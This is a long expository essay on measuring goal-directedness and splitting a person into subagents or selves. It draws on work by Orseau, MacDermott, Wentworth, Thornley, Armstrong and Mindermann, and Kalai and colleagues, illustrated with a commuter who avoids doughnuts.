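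Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent had one of the balloons as its goal. The candidate devices responded only to what was in front of them and to their own last move. The table gives the negative natural logarithms of D and G, so the lower number marks the better explanation, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

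| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The inefficient triangle still counts as an agent, because a device would have been unlikely to reach such a remote balloon. The triangle that changed its mind counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed the agents in that row to switch goals occasionally. Without switching, the agent's figure is 92.1 and the device explanation fits much better. People change their minds too, so an observer who assumes they have one fixed goal may mistake them for devices.

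Orseau and colleagues' calculation assumes "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs, but when we divide up a person, the system's boundary is what is in dispute. The result also depends on the list of goals. Someone might say that the wall-following triangle wanted to avoid walls, but that goal wasn't on the list, so it couldn't raise the agent model's score. The formula also compares only agent and device models, so one will come out as more probable even when both explain the behaviour badly. For example, the randomly moving triangle was classed as a device with a probability of 92 per cent.

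For Mara's evenings alone, the formula gives exactly one half. The device explanation is that Mara habitually picks route B at some unknown rate, and the agent explanation is that Mara wants to avoid doughnuts but errs at some unknown rate. If the observer has no prior view about either rate, the two explanations assign the same probability to any record of Bs and As. For the observer to tell them apart, circumstances have to change, such as by the bakery closing.

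### How much a goal improves prediction

A related measure drops the devices and compares the goal with random behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The observer first picks out a decision and a utility function, and then considers policies that pursue this utility with varying reliability but are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, such a policy chooses each action with probability

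P(action) = exp(β × U(action)) / (sum of exp(β × U) over all n actions),

where U is the action's expected utility. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows the policy picks the best action more and more reliably. The score is then

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P(action) − ln(1/n)],

where the average is over the actions that the system really takes. In other words, the observer chooses the β that predicts best and asks how far it beats a random guess.

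MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 8 times in 10. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A model that gives each direction a probability of 0.5 gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always finds the cheese. Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels it out.

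Mara at the bakery counter resembles this mouse, since she buys a doughnut 8 times in 10 and so scores 0.19 for wanting doughnuts. If the evening planner is the agent and the craving is part of her environment, she scores 0.08 for avoiding doughnuts, because she chooses route B 7 times in 10. If the boundary encloses all of Mara, a single attitude to doughnuts has to explain both decisions. She eats 24 doughnuts in 100 days on average, while someone who made both decisions by tossing a coin would eat 25. Her score for doughnuts is now less than 0.001, although neither decision is random.

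An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can choose some variables and take the highest MEG across all the utility functions that depend on them. If the variables include the system's own actions, anything that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because it can count as wanting to do whatever it does. If they leave out what the system cares about, the score can be far too low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence of a goal that a set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that there is no goal.

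They also found that optimal behaviour scores lower when the goal is easier to reach. In a small simulated world with a cliff, the score fell when they enlarged the target from one square per side to four. More policies do well when the target is large, so success is weaker evidence of trying. For the same reason, arriving at work on time is stronger evidence that someone wants to be punctual when the trains are unreliable.

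Some features of MEG make it hard to infer what a person wants from their score. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because MEG doesn't distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it. (MacDermott and colleagues suggest a minus sign for systems that do worse than random.) MEG also doesn't reliably separate ends from means. If someone's decisions affect her chance of buying a house only through her savings, she will score at least as high for wanting savings as for wanting the house. Computing the score requires trying different policies in the environment, or at least knowing what they would lead to, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. We have the 8 in 10 figure for Mara, but nobody has a comparable figure for most people's decisions.

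### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such measures can't be objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for finding it, so the measures can't distinguish a mouse searching eagerly from one wandering about. The mouse's goal is also vague. The mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or only an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in one maze fits all of these.

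Rajcic and Søgaard's other example is more damaging for models of divided people. Two mice move at the same time, each taking account of what the other will do. MEG's usual model has a single agent in an environment that doesn't anticipate the agent's choices, so the observer needs game theory and further assumptions about whether the mice are competing and what each knows. The amount of calculation also grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This problem doesn't arise when modelling an evening planner facing a craving, because the craving only reacts to a smell, but it would arise with two strategic subagents in one person.

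They conclude that a score of goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits the system. That seems right, but how well the model predicts is still a matter of fact once the observer has fixed the boundary, the variables and the candidate goals, much as Dennett held about the intentional stance. The remaining disagreement is about how to choose those inputs.

### Predicting people without naming their goals

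The rivals so far, a table of reflexes and a coin, have been simple. Centaur is a far stronger rival. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 preprint and then presented it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained it only to predict what the participants did, and did not build in a reward function or a planner.

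Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of its training. Its average error, measured as minus the log probability of each choice, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. Centaur therefore gave a probability of roughly 64 per cent to the choice that someone actually made, compared with 57 per cent for the psychologists' models. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had such a model.

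It also predicted people's choices well in some unfamiliar tasks. Its training data included a game about spaceships searching for treasure, and it predicted choices well in a version with magic carpets. It was also tested on a task with three slot machines, after training on tasks with other numbers of machines but never three. Its error was 0.42, while the specialised model's error was 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 for random guessing.

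Critics have mostly objected to calling Centaur a model of the mind. Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests that some of its success may come from learning the peculiarities of its dataset. Jeffery Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

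Musslick (2025) doubts that Centaur can yet reliably stand in for participants, but points out that a simulator needn't reproduce the mechanism. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein accurately without modelling how the protein folds in a living cell. If Centaur can likewise predict behaviour without reproducing the process behind it, its lack of an explicit goal is no evidence that people lack goals.

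Several of the models that Centaur outperformed are agent models. Some describe people as learning which actions bring rewards, and one, prospect theory, describes how they weigh gains, losses and risks. Centaur's better predictions show that these models miss regularities in what people do. Participants are therefore weak agents in the predictive sense, meaning that treating them purely as such agents leaves some of their predictable behaviour unexplained.

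Centaur's accuracy is much weaker evidence against agent models in general, partly because its input describes people's goals in words, where an agent model would use a reward function. The transcripts include the instructions, one of which tells participants that their goal is to choose the slot machines that will give them the most points. We can't tell from Centaur's accuracy how much its predictions depend on these instructions.

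Centaur is also enormous, whereas an agent model can be useful because it is short. Orseau and colleagues illustrate this with the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. The network can play well by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is one short sentence. If devices can be arbitrary computer programs, some will compute what an agent would do and then do it, so a sufficiently flexible model without explicit goals can match an agent model by containing one.

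A small model with no goals would be a more serious challenge to the agent model, especially if it still predicted people's behaviour accurately after the incentives changed. For example, an experimenter could tell people halfway through the slot-machine task to start trying to lose points.

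## When do conflicting parts add up to one agent?

The pizza eater who keeps whichever of mushroom or pepperoni she already has is hard to describe as one agent but easy to describe as two. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth imagines a committee inside her, with one member who likes pepperoni and another who likes mushrooms. She swaps one pizza for another only if neither member loses by it. Suppose the members value the pizzas as follows:

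| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni with extra cheese | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Mushroom and pepperoni | 3 | 3 |

Suppose one part of a woman prefers pepperoni pizza, another part prefers mushroom, and either part can veto a swap. She will keep whichever pizza she already has, because one part vetoes each swap between them. She never trades in a circle, because every swap she accepts raises the sum of the two parts' utilities.

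Without the extra cheese, a single utility function could almost describe her. An observer could score the other four pizzas 0, 1, 1 and 2, and add that she doesn't bother to swap between equals. The extra cheese rules this out, like the small payment she refused earlier, because it makes the pepperoni pizza better but she still won't give up mushroom for it.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) uses this kind of test to distinguish indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gains a dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg.

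A committee with vetoes describes indecision better than temptation. When Mara buys a doughnut, part of her would rather not eat it. If that part had a veto, she would never buy one. A reader of *Why Subagents?* raised a similar worry about people whose parts fight for control instead of waiting for everyone's consent. Another reader replied that the committee should include only the parts strong enough to block the decision at hand. That makes the model fit cases like Mara's, but only by removing the objecting part from the committee whenever it loses.

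### How many members does a committee need?

An observer could describe the eater with two members, or add eight more who share the rankings those two agree on. Mathematicians call the smallest number that works the order dimension of her preferences. Hers is two, because a single member would rank all the pizzas in one line, leaving no gaps in her preferences.

Longer menus can require more members. Suppose a menu offers every combination of ham, olives and peppers, and a diner accepts a swap only if the new pizza has all the old toppings plus at least one more. She won't swap ham alone for olives and peppers, so some member must rank ham alone higher. Similarly, some member must rank olives alone above ham and peppers.

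The member who ranks ham alone above olives and peppers together can't also be the one who ranks olives alone above ham and peppers together. Olives and peppers must be at least as good as olives alone, and ham and peppers at least as good as ham alone, so that member would have to rank ham alone above ham alone. The same argument applies to peppers, so the diner needs three members, and three are enough if each cares about one topping. With ten toppings, she would need ten members.

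An observer who offered this diner only two toppings would infer only two members. Order dimension is therefore the smallest number of members that can reproduce her choices on a given menu, not a count of parts inside her head. *Why Subagents?* adds that infinitely many options may require infinitely many members.

Committees can also represent someone whose preferences depend on how she reached her present position. In Wentworth's example, a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. An observer can treat New York after Washington and New York after Philadelphia as two different states. The traveller can never swap one for the other, so her preferences have a gap between them, which a committee can represent.

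Wentworth was thinking of financial markets, where the hidden fact is how wealth is divided among the traders. After some traders have grown rich and others poor, the market as a whole will hold different assets, even if prices return to their old level. In a person, the hidden fact might be which part has been getting its way lately.

Wentworth hypothesises that in most situations people behave roughly like a committee of utility maximisers. But any finite set of preferences without cycles fits some committee, so finding a committee that fits a person's past choices is little evidence for the hypothesis. It would be much better evidence if a small committee, fitted to a person's choices from one set of options, also predicted their choices from another.

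### Deals between the members

Four years later, Wentworth had changed his mind about whether such a committee would last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell argue that the committee's members have reason to make deals, and that these deals push them towards a single utility function.

Suppose the eater gets a new pizza each evening and at most one chance to swap it. Over 100 evenings, she has 20 chances to swap pepperoni for mushroom and 60 chances to swap mushroom for pepperoni with extra cheese. Her committee vetoes all 80 swaps. If it allowed them all, the pepperoni member would lose 1 on each of the 20 evenings and gain 1.5 on each of the 60, for a net gain of 70. The mushroom member would gain 1 on each of the 20 and lose 0.5 on each of the 60, for a net loss of 10, so it would refuse to allow them all.

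Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a lottery in which the pepperoni member gives up its veto for certain and the mushroom member gives up its own with a probability of one third. On average, the eater gains 20 mushroom pizzas and gives up 20, so the net effect is to replace 20 ordinary pepperoni pizzas with 20 that have extra cheese. Each member gains 10 on average.

Whatever the result of the draw, one utility function can now describe her choices from this menu. If the mushroom member loses its veto, she ranks extra cheese above mushroom and mushroom above ordinary pepperoni. If it keeps its veto, she ranks both mushroom and extra cheese above ordinary pepperoni but won't swap either of them for the other, so an observer can assign them equal utility. Wentworth and Lorell claim that the members can make such a deal whenever one option beats another and a third is unranked against both.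 Their argument is intuitive, and they leave a rigorous version to others.

The members must be able to bind themselves, because one of them will regret the deal after the draw. If the mushroom member keeps its veto, the pepperoni member is 20 worse off than with no deal. If the mushroom member loses its veto, it is 10 worse off itself. The members must also agree on which offers are likely, or there may be no odds that both would accept (although they could then bet against each other). Someone also has to look ahead when making the deal, but the members in the pizza model look no further than the next swap. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or evolution could have done this beforehand.

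The parts of a person meet these conditions unevenly. A shard doesn't anticipate other parts, so it can't negotiate. Strategic subagents share a memory, which should help them agree on what offers to expect, though a change of mood can change what they recall. Binding agreements are harder to make, since no court will enforce a promise Mara makes in the evening about what she will do in the morning. People can sometimes bind themselves with deposits and standing orders instead.

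The lottery may be the easiest condition to replace, because parts that face the same choice repeatedly can take turns. If the mushroom member gave way every third time, both members would still gain 10 over the 100 evenings, without relying on a single draw. So if Wentworth and Lorell are right, people's preferences should have the fewest gaps in choices they make every week, such as what to have for dinner, and the most in choices they make once or twice in a lifetime, such as which career to follow.

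### Do unranked options cost her anything?

A money pump is a series of swaps that leaves someone with less than she started with. Suppose a diner holding pepperoni with extra cheese accepts mushroom, since she doesn't prefer what she has. She then accepts ordinary pepperoni for the same reason, and ends up with a pizza she likes less than her first. The original eater avoids this by refusing both swaps. But if she starts with ordinary pepperoni, her rule makes her refuse mushroom, so she never gets to swap mushroom for pepperoni with extra cheese.

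Thornley argues that people with gaps in their preferences can avoid both losses. His rule for the first case is never to settle for an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. The diner who gave up extra cheese for mushroom should therefore keep the mushroom, and doing so doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer ordinary pepperoni to it. Thornley proves that following this rule never requires anyone to act against her preferences if three assumptions hold. Her strict preferences must be transitive (if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z), she must know which offers are coming, and she must be able to reason backwards from the last one.

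In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley adds a broader rule called Caprice, which rules out any plan if another available plan is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. If the eater has ordinary pepperoni and knows both swaps are coming, she accepts mushroom to get to extra cheese. Her members don't have to make a deal, and she still has no preference between mushroom and extra cheese.

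Wentworth replied that Caprice requires her to know in advance which offers will come. Even people who plan ahead may not know whether anyone will offer them extra cheese tomorrow. Thornley had already argued that missing an unforeseen offer is no more a flaw in someone's preferences than failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. This argument is convincing for offers she has no idea might come, but less so when she knows the odds. Over the 100 evenings, for example, the vetoes predictably leave both members worse off on average.

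Caprice could handle known odds by comparing the average results of whole plans, but this brings Thornley's view closer to Wentworth and Lorell's. If the eater can also choose between plans at random, any plan that Caprice allows is the best plan for some weighted sum of the two members' numbers. An onlooker who watched her carry out one such plan could describe her as one agent with one utility function. The remaining difference is that Thornley's eater can change the weights for her next plan, whereas a binding deal would fix them.

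A reader also objected that Caprice would fill the gaps in an agent's preferences over time, because each choice between unranked options restricts later ones. Thornley accepted that this could happen, but only once the agent had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take very long or never happen. A person may well die before her choices have filled most of the gaps.

Johan Gustafsson defends the opposing view in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He argues that trying to escape money pumps by being resolute, or sticking to an earlier plan, creates its own problems. Thornley's rule does make the past matter in a way that some will find odd. Two diners with the same tastes may face the same choice between mushroom and ordinary pepperoni, yet only one must refuse the pepperoni, because she turned down extra cheese an hour ago. But this seems realistic as a description of people,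 since many of us hate to accept something worse than what we have already refused.

### Can an agent be made of agents?

In Wentworth's original model, the members are utility maximisers but the committee is not, so the whole is a different kind of thing from its parts. This is awkward if a part has parts of its own. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), an edited conversation with the language model Claude, Jan Kulveit explains why he wants a theory that avoids this problem. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not satisfy him, because a contract isn't an agent. He also wants the theory to represent beliefs and goals at every level, and conflicts between levels, such as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal.

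Following Dennett, Kulveit counts a collection of agents as an agent if it is useful to treat the whole as having beliefs and desires. By this test a corporation often counts as an agent, while a random crowd probably doesn't. He applies the same idea to single minds, and thinks that people differ in how their parts are organised. Some have something like an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, while Kulveit tries to get his desires to cooperate. He hopes that a good theory could express what it means for a person to be kind to her own parts, but he doesn't have one yet.

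A comment on the conversation gives a small model in which two agents do not together form a third agent. Each of two players can choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin. A decision counts as intended if, for some beliefs and some utility function, it is better than every alternative. If both players toss, each toss can be intended, because a player who thinks the other would predict a fixed choice does best by being unpredictable.

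Nobody can describe the pair as intending the same result. Their tosses make all four combinations of heads and tails equally likely, so the pair's expected utility is the average of the four utilities. At least one combination must be worth at least that average, and the pair could have chosen it. Mara's goal-directedness scores are similar, in that her craving and her evening planner each score above zero but Mara as a whole scores almost zero.

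The researcher Richard Ngo has sketched a theory of coalitional agency, in which agents are coalitions of cooperating and competing subagents, each of which may be a coalition too. The standard way to merge several utility maximisers is to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo finds this too inflexible. Suppose two parts of a person each want as many hours of a free Saturday as possible. A weighted sum gives the whole day to the part with the greater weight, and if the weights are equal, any division is as good as any other. Each part also has a reason to exaggerate its needs.

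Ngo would prefer the parts to agree on a procedure in which none of them gains by cheating, as when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. He suggests prediction markets to settle what to believe, auctions to decide which part controls an action, and votes to settle what to value. A defender of weighted sums could answer that parts with full information and binding promises could always find a weighted sum that served them at least as well, on average, as any other procedure. But a person's parts lack full information and can't make binding promises, so Ngo's concern about cheating is more relevant to people than to ideal agents. In 2025 Ngo described his ideas as tentative, and they don't yet predict when a person's parts will act as one agent.

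### Pooling probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, work out the mathematics of a simpler kind of composite agent. They mainly have language models in mind, but they also use people as examples. They describe an agent by the probability it gives to each outcome, and treat a high probability as a strong preference, so a hungry agent gives a high probability to eating. To combine several agents, they multiply the members' probabilities for each outcome, after raising each one to the power of that member's weight:

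P(outcome) = P₁(outcome)^w₁ × P₂(outcome)^w₂ × … / Z,

where the weights w sum to 1, and Z is the number that makes the pooled probabilities sum to 1. A member's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that it gave to that outcome. The member benefits from joining if its average utility is higher under the pooled probabilities than under its own.

When there are only two outcomes, no member can benefit without another losing. If Mara's craving gives a doughnut a probability of 0.8, her evening planner gives it 0.3, and they have equal weights, the pooled probability is 0.57. This leaves the craving worse off by 0.32 and the planner by 0.23. A member benefits only if the pooled probability of its preferred outcome is higher than its own. Because the pooled probability always lies between those of the two members, at most one of them can benefit, and only if both prefer the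 same outcome.

With three or more outcomes, every member can benefit. Suppose two parts of a person both strongly favour staying in, but one sometimes wants to go to the gym and the other to the pub:

| | Stay in | Gym | Pub |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Second part | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Pooled, with equal weights | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Each part gains about 0.13. Each part nearly vetoes the other's outing by giving it such a low probability, which makes their shared favourite even more likely. The first part counts as better off even though its chance of going to the gym has fallen from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent.

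Lee and colleagues also prove that simply averaging the members' probabilities can never benefit one member without harming another. Averaging is like letting a randomly chosen part decide each evening, so the first part would end up in the pub on 5 per cent of evenings. In this example, both parts would lose about 0.23.

Lee and colleagues prove that even with multiplication, some groups have at least one member who loses, whatever the weights. What benefits a whole may also harm one of its parts. Someone may gain from joining a hard-working team, for example, while the part of her that wants to sleep loses.

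The pool is the same kind of object as its members, as Kulveit wanted. Replacing a member with parts that pool to it doesn't change the whole, as long as the parts divide that member's weight between them. But the pool leaves out strategy, because the formula combines fixed probabilities and no member adjusts to what another will do. Treating probabilities as preferences is also more natural for a language model, which is trained to give high probabilities to the text in its data, than for a person who expects to eat a doughnut and wishes she wouldn't.

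The result for two outcomes depends on this assumption. Lee and colleagues show that all members can benefit if what they want differs from what they expect. Suppose one part of Mara wants a doughnut and another wants to avoid doughnuts, but each gives the outcome it wants a probability of only 0.1. If they pool their probabilities equally, each gets what it wants half the time.

An observer can also split the same composite agent in many ways. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent in their model that gives every outcome some probability can be divided into any number of different parts. With two equally weighted parts, the observer can choose almost any first part and then calculate the second. For each outcome, the observer squares the composite agent's probability and divides it by the first part's probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

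For example, the person who stays in on 97.8 per cent of evenings might consist of the two parts in the table, which both gain from being together. She might also consist of a part that gives all three outcomes the same probability and a part that gives staying in a probability of 99.98 per cent. In this second pair, the first part neither gains nor loses from the pool, and the second loses about 0.19. Both pairs produce the same pooled probabilities, so we can't tell from her evenings whether her parts are better off together.

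## Why does behaviour not reveal a unique decomposition?

An observer can split Lee and colleagues' composite agent into many different sets of parts without changing anything it does. The more familiar division between what a person wants and how well she chooses has the same problem. When Mara buys a doughnut, she may want it and be choosing well, or she may not want it and be choosing badly. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by assuming that people choose well apart from random slips. But many human errors are systematic, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much an observer can infer without that assumption.

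They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which together produce her policy:

p(R) = policy

Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, even if the observer knows a person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations she never meets. Any reward function can produce any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof only needs a planner that produces this person's policy whatever reward function it receives.

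### Five explanations of one commuter

Suppose Mara now picks route B every evening, and always buys a doughnut if roadworks send her past the bakery. Most people would say that she wants to avoid doughnuts, plans sensibly in the evening and gives in when she smells them. As before, she counts a doughnut as a harm of 5 and the longer walk as a harm of 3. The table compares this intended explanation with four others that fit her behaviour equally well.

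| Explanation | Planner | Route B | Route A | Buy | Walk on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Looks ahead and picks the best route, but always buys at the counter | −3 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Perfect | Always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Picks B and buys, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perverse | Always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
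| Reversed | Looks ahead and picks the worst route, but always buys at the counter | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the perfect, indifferent and perverse explanations degenerate. The perfect Mara gets the maximum reward for whatever she does, so she never makes a mistake. The indifferent Mara wants nothing and follows a rule, while the perverse Mara does only things she hates.

These explanations make the same predictions, but they have very different implications for anyone who wants to help Mara. A friend who accepts the intended explanation would keep doughnuts away from her. If Mara is perfect, the friend should leave her alone, and if she is indifferent, it makes no difference what the friend does. If she is perverse, the friend should stop her from doing whatever she is about to do.

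The reversed explanation is more plausible than it looks. Someone might think that Mara enjoys doughnuts more than a long walk, but talks herself out of them every evening because of needless guilt. Someone who believed this would send her past the bakery.

Researchers already knew that behaviour does not fully determine rewards. For example, doubling every reward leaves behaviour unchanged, but this ambiguity is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Some other ambiguities disappear if an observer can watch a perfect chooser in enough different environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward doesn't disappear in this way, and it can lead to very bad outcomes.

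Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much a person can lose when a helper doesn't know their reward function. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which the person's loss is at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose a helper can give Mara a doughnut or withhold it, and one of these is worth 1 to her and the other 0. If the helper doesn't know which she prefers and tosses a coin, she loses half a point on average, and no other method guarantees a smaller average loss.

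### Does the simplest explanation win?

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length, or Kolmogorov complexity (K), which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs something. We might hope that the theory that Mara wants to avoid doughnuts but gives in to the smell would take a much shorter program than a theory that she is rewarded for everything she does.

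It can't be much shorter, because anyone who has a program for the intended explanation also has most of a program for the policy. They only need to add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. If this instruction has length a, then

K(policy) ≤ K(intended pair) + a.

Anyone who has a program for the policy can also turn it into a degenerate pair. For the perfect Mara, they would add an instruction to give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and to pick the action with the highest reward. If this instruction has length b, then

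K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(policy) + b ≤ K(intended pair) + a + b.

The same steps work from any other pair that fits the behaviour, including the simplest one, so each degenerate pair is about as simple as any pair can be. For example, if the intended pair took a billion symbols and the two instructions took 100 each, a degenerate pair would take at most a billion and 200. The reversed pair is also close to the intended one in simplicity, because an observer can get it by putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function.

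The instruction lengths a and b depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which both instructions are short. In the reviews of an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) for the machine learning conference NIPS, one reviewer objected that the draft put no upper limit on the length of these instructions. If they were long, "about as simple" would mean little. The complaint is fair, but ordinary programming languages can express both instructions in a few lines, while a full description of human behaviour would be enormous.

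Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for a stronger claim, though they do not prove it. They think the intended pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, mainly because it has to contain so much information about mistakes. A preference for simplicity would then favour the wrong answers. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair for one of these people would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake. The perfect and indifferent planners never make mistakes, which takes very little space to state.

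This argument has a gap, because the intended pair could take many symbols to describe and still give the shortest explanation available. If human brains really contained a reward function and a planner, the shortest program for someone's policy might write out that pair and then run it. A program for a degenerate pair would need all of that plus a few more symbols, so simplicity would slightly favour the intended pair.

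Armstrong and Mindermann reply in effect that thinkers have searched for thousands of years for a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour, without finding one. They admit that this is only suggestive. But even if the intended pair were the shortest, it would be shorter than the reversed pair by no more than a couple of minus signs. That difference might depend on whether "seek" or "avoid" is shorter in the chosen language, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to override someone's choices.

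### Why watching for longer does not help

New observations can help an observer who knows only part of a policy. If the bakery closed for a month and Mara switched to route A, any explanation that had predicted route B would be wrong. But for every reward function, some planner would still fit both her old and new behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, and such an observer can learn nothing more by watching her.

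Probability theory gives the same answer. After seeing some behaviour, an observer should update the odds between the intended and reversed explanations as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(behaviour | intended) / P(behaviour | reversed)

Both explanations give the behaviour the same probability, so the ratio of the two probabilities is always 1. Someone who starts out thinking the intended explanation is three times as likely as the reversed one will still think so after observing a thousand mornings at the bakery.

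*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that defends Armstrong and Mindermann's result, compares this with a joke theory of physics in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could tell the two theories apart, but physicists needn't worry, because they could use either to make predictions. With preferences, the choice matters because a helper who acts on the wrong reward function may do harm.

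A comment on the essay gives a more alarming example than doughnuts. An AI system might decide that a man doesn't really want coffee and drinks it only because of some limitation, such as being unable to wake up without it. It might also decide that he wants heroin and is making a mistake by never trying it, because if he tried it, he would behave as though he wanted it. Each theory predicts exactly what he does when combined with a suitable account of his irrationality.

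Such theories predict behaviour equally well, so Dennett's test of agency can't distinguish between them either. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* therefore separates his intentional stance from a "preference stance", which observers adopt to work out what would satisfy someone.

### How many selves can explain a person's choices?

Economists face a related problem when they explain inconsistent choices by dividing a person into several selves. In a well-known example, a diner picks chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking of the three dishes can explain both choices. They violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that someone who picks steak from a menu should also pick it from any shorter version of that menu that still includes it.

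Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, allow the diner to have several rankings. A set of rankings explains her choices if, for every menu, at least one ranking places her choice above everything else on that menu. Two rankings are enough here, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. She might infer from frog's legs on the menu that the kitchen is good enough to cook a steak well.

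Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings can explain any pattern of choices among N options. The proof starts with an option b that the person doesn't choose from the full menu. Each of the other N − 1 options gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If she chooses something other than b, the ranking that puts her choice first explains it. If she chooses b, the menu must be missing at least one option, and the ranking with that option first explains her choice because b comes next.

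For the diner, we can let b be chicken. One ranking is then steak, chicken, frog's legs, and the other is the reverse. These two rankings explain her choices, but they would also have explained any other choices, as long as she didn't pick chicken from the full menu. There are 24 possible patterns of choice from the menus with two or three of these dishes. Only six fit a single ranking, but some pair of rankings can explain each of the other 18.

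A model with enough selves can therefore explain any pattern of choices. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as the number of options grows, the proportion of patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain shrinks towards zero, so a model with only a few selves excludes a lot. We would learn a lot about a person if we found that two rankings explained her choices from every possible menu drawn from 20 dishes, but this might be hard to find out. Demuynck's (2010) *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior* shows that checking whether a given number of rankings can explain a set of choices is NP-complete for two or more rankings, so no known method is fast in every case.

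Even the smallest number of rankings that can explain a person's choices may have little to do with their motives. If a guest at a tea party always chooses the second-largest slice of cake, the natural explanation is that she wants cake but doesn't want to look greedy. Yet with 16 slices, an observer would need four rankings to explain her choices. For a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale, the observer would need at least 41 rankings if there were 100 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this voter may be better described as balancing two opposed considerations in every choice than as applying one of many rankings each time.

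Choices that seem to come from two selves taking turns can also fit a single ranking. Suppose a diner picks the healthiest dish if any dish scores above 6 for health, and otherwise picks the tastiest. One ranking explains all her choices, with the dishes that score above 6 first, in order of health, and the rest below them in order of taste.

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, study selves that all contribute to each decision. They find that even if a researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine, the theory typically has no testable implications unless the researcher limits the number of selves. Their 2012 working paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, shows that under an extra technical assumption, a model generally needs at most five utility functions for every "mistake" in someone's choices. In an earlier version, *Revealed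 Conflicting Preferences* (2008), the mistakes are violations of the independence rule that the steak-eating diner broke.

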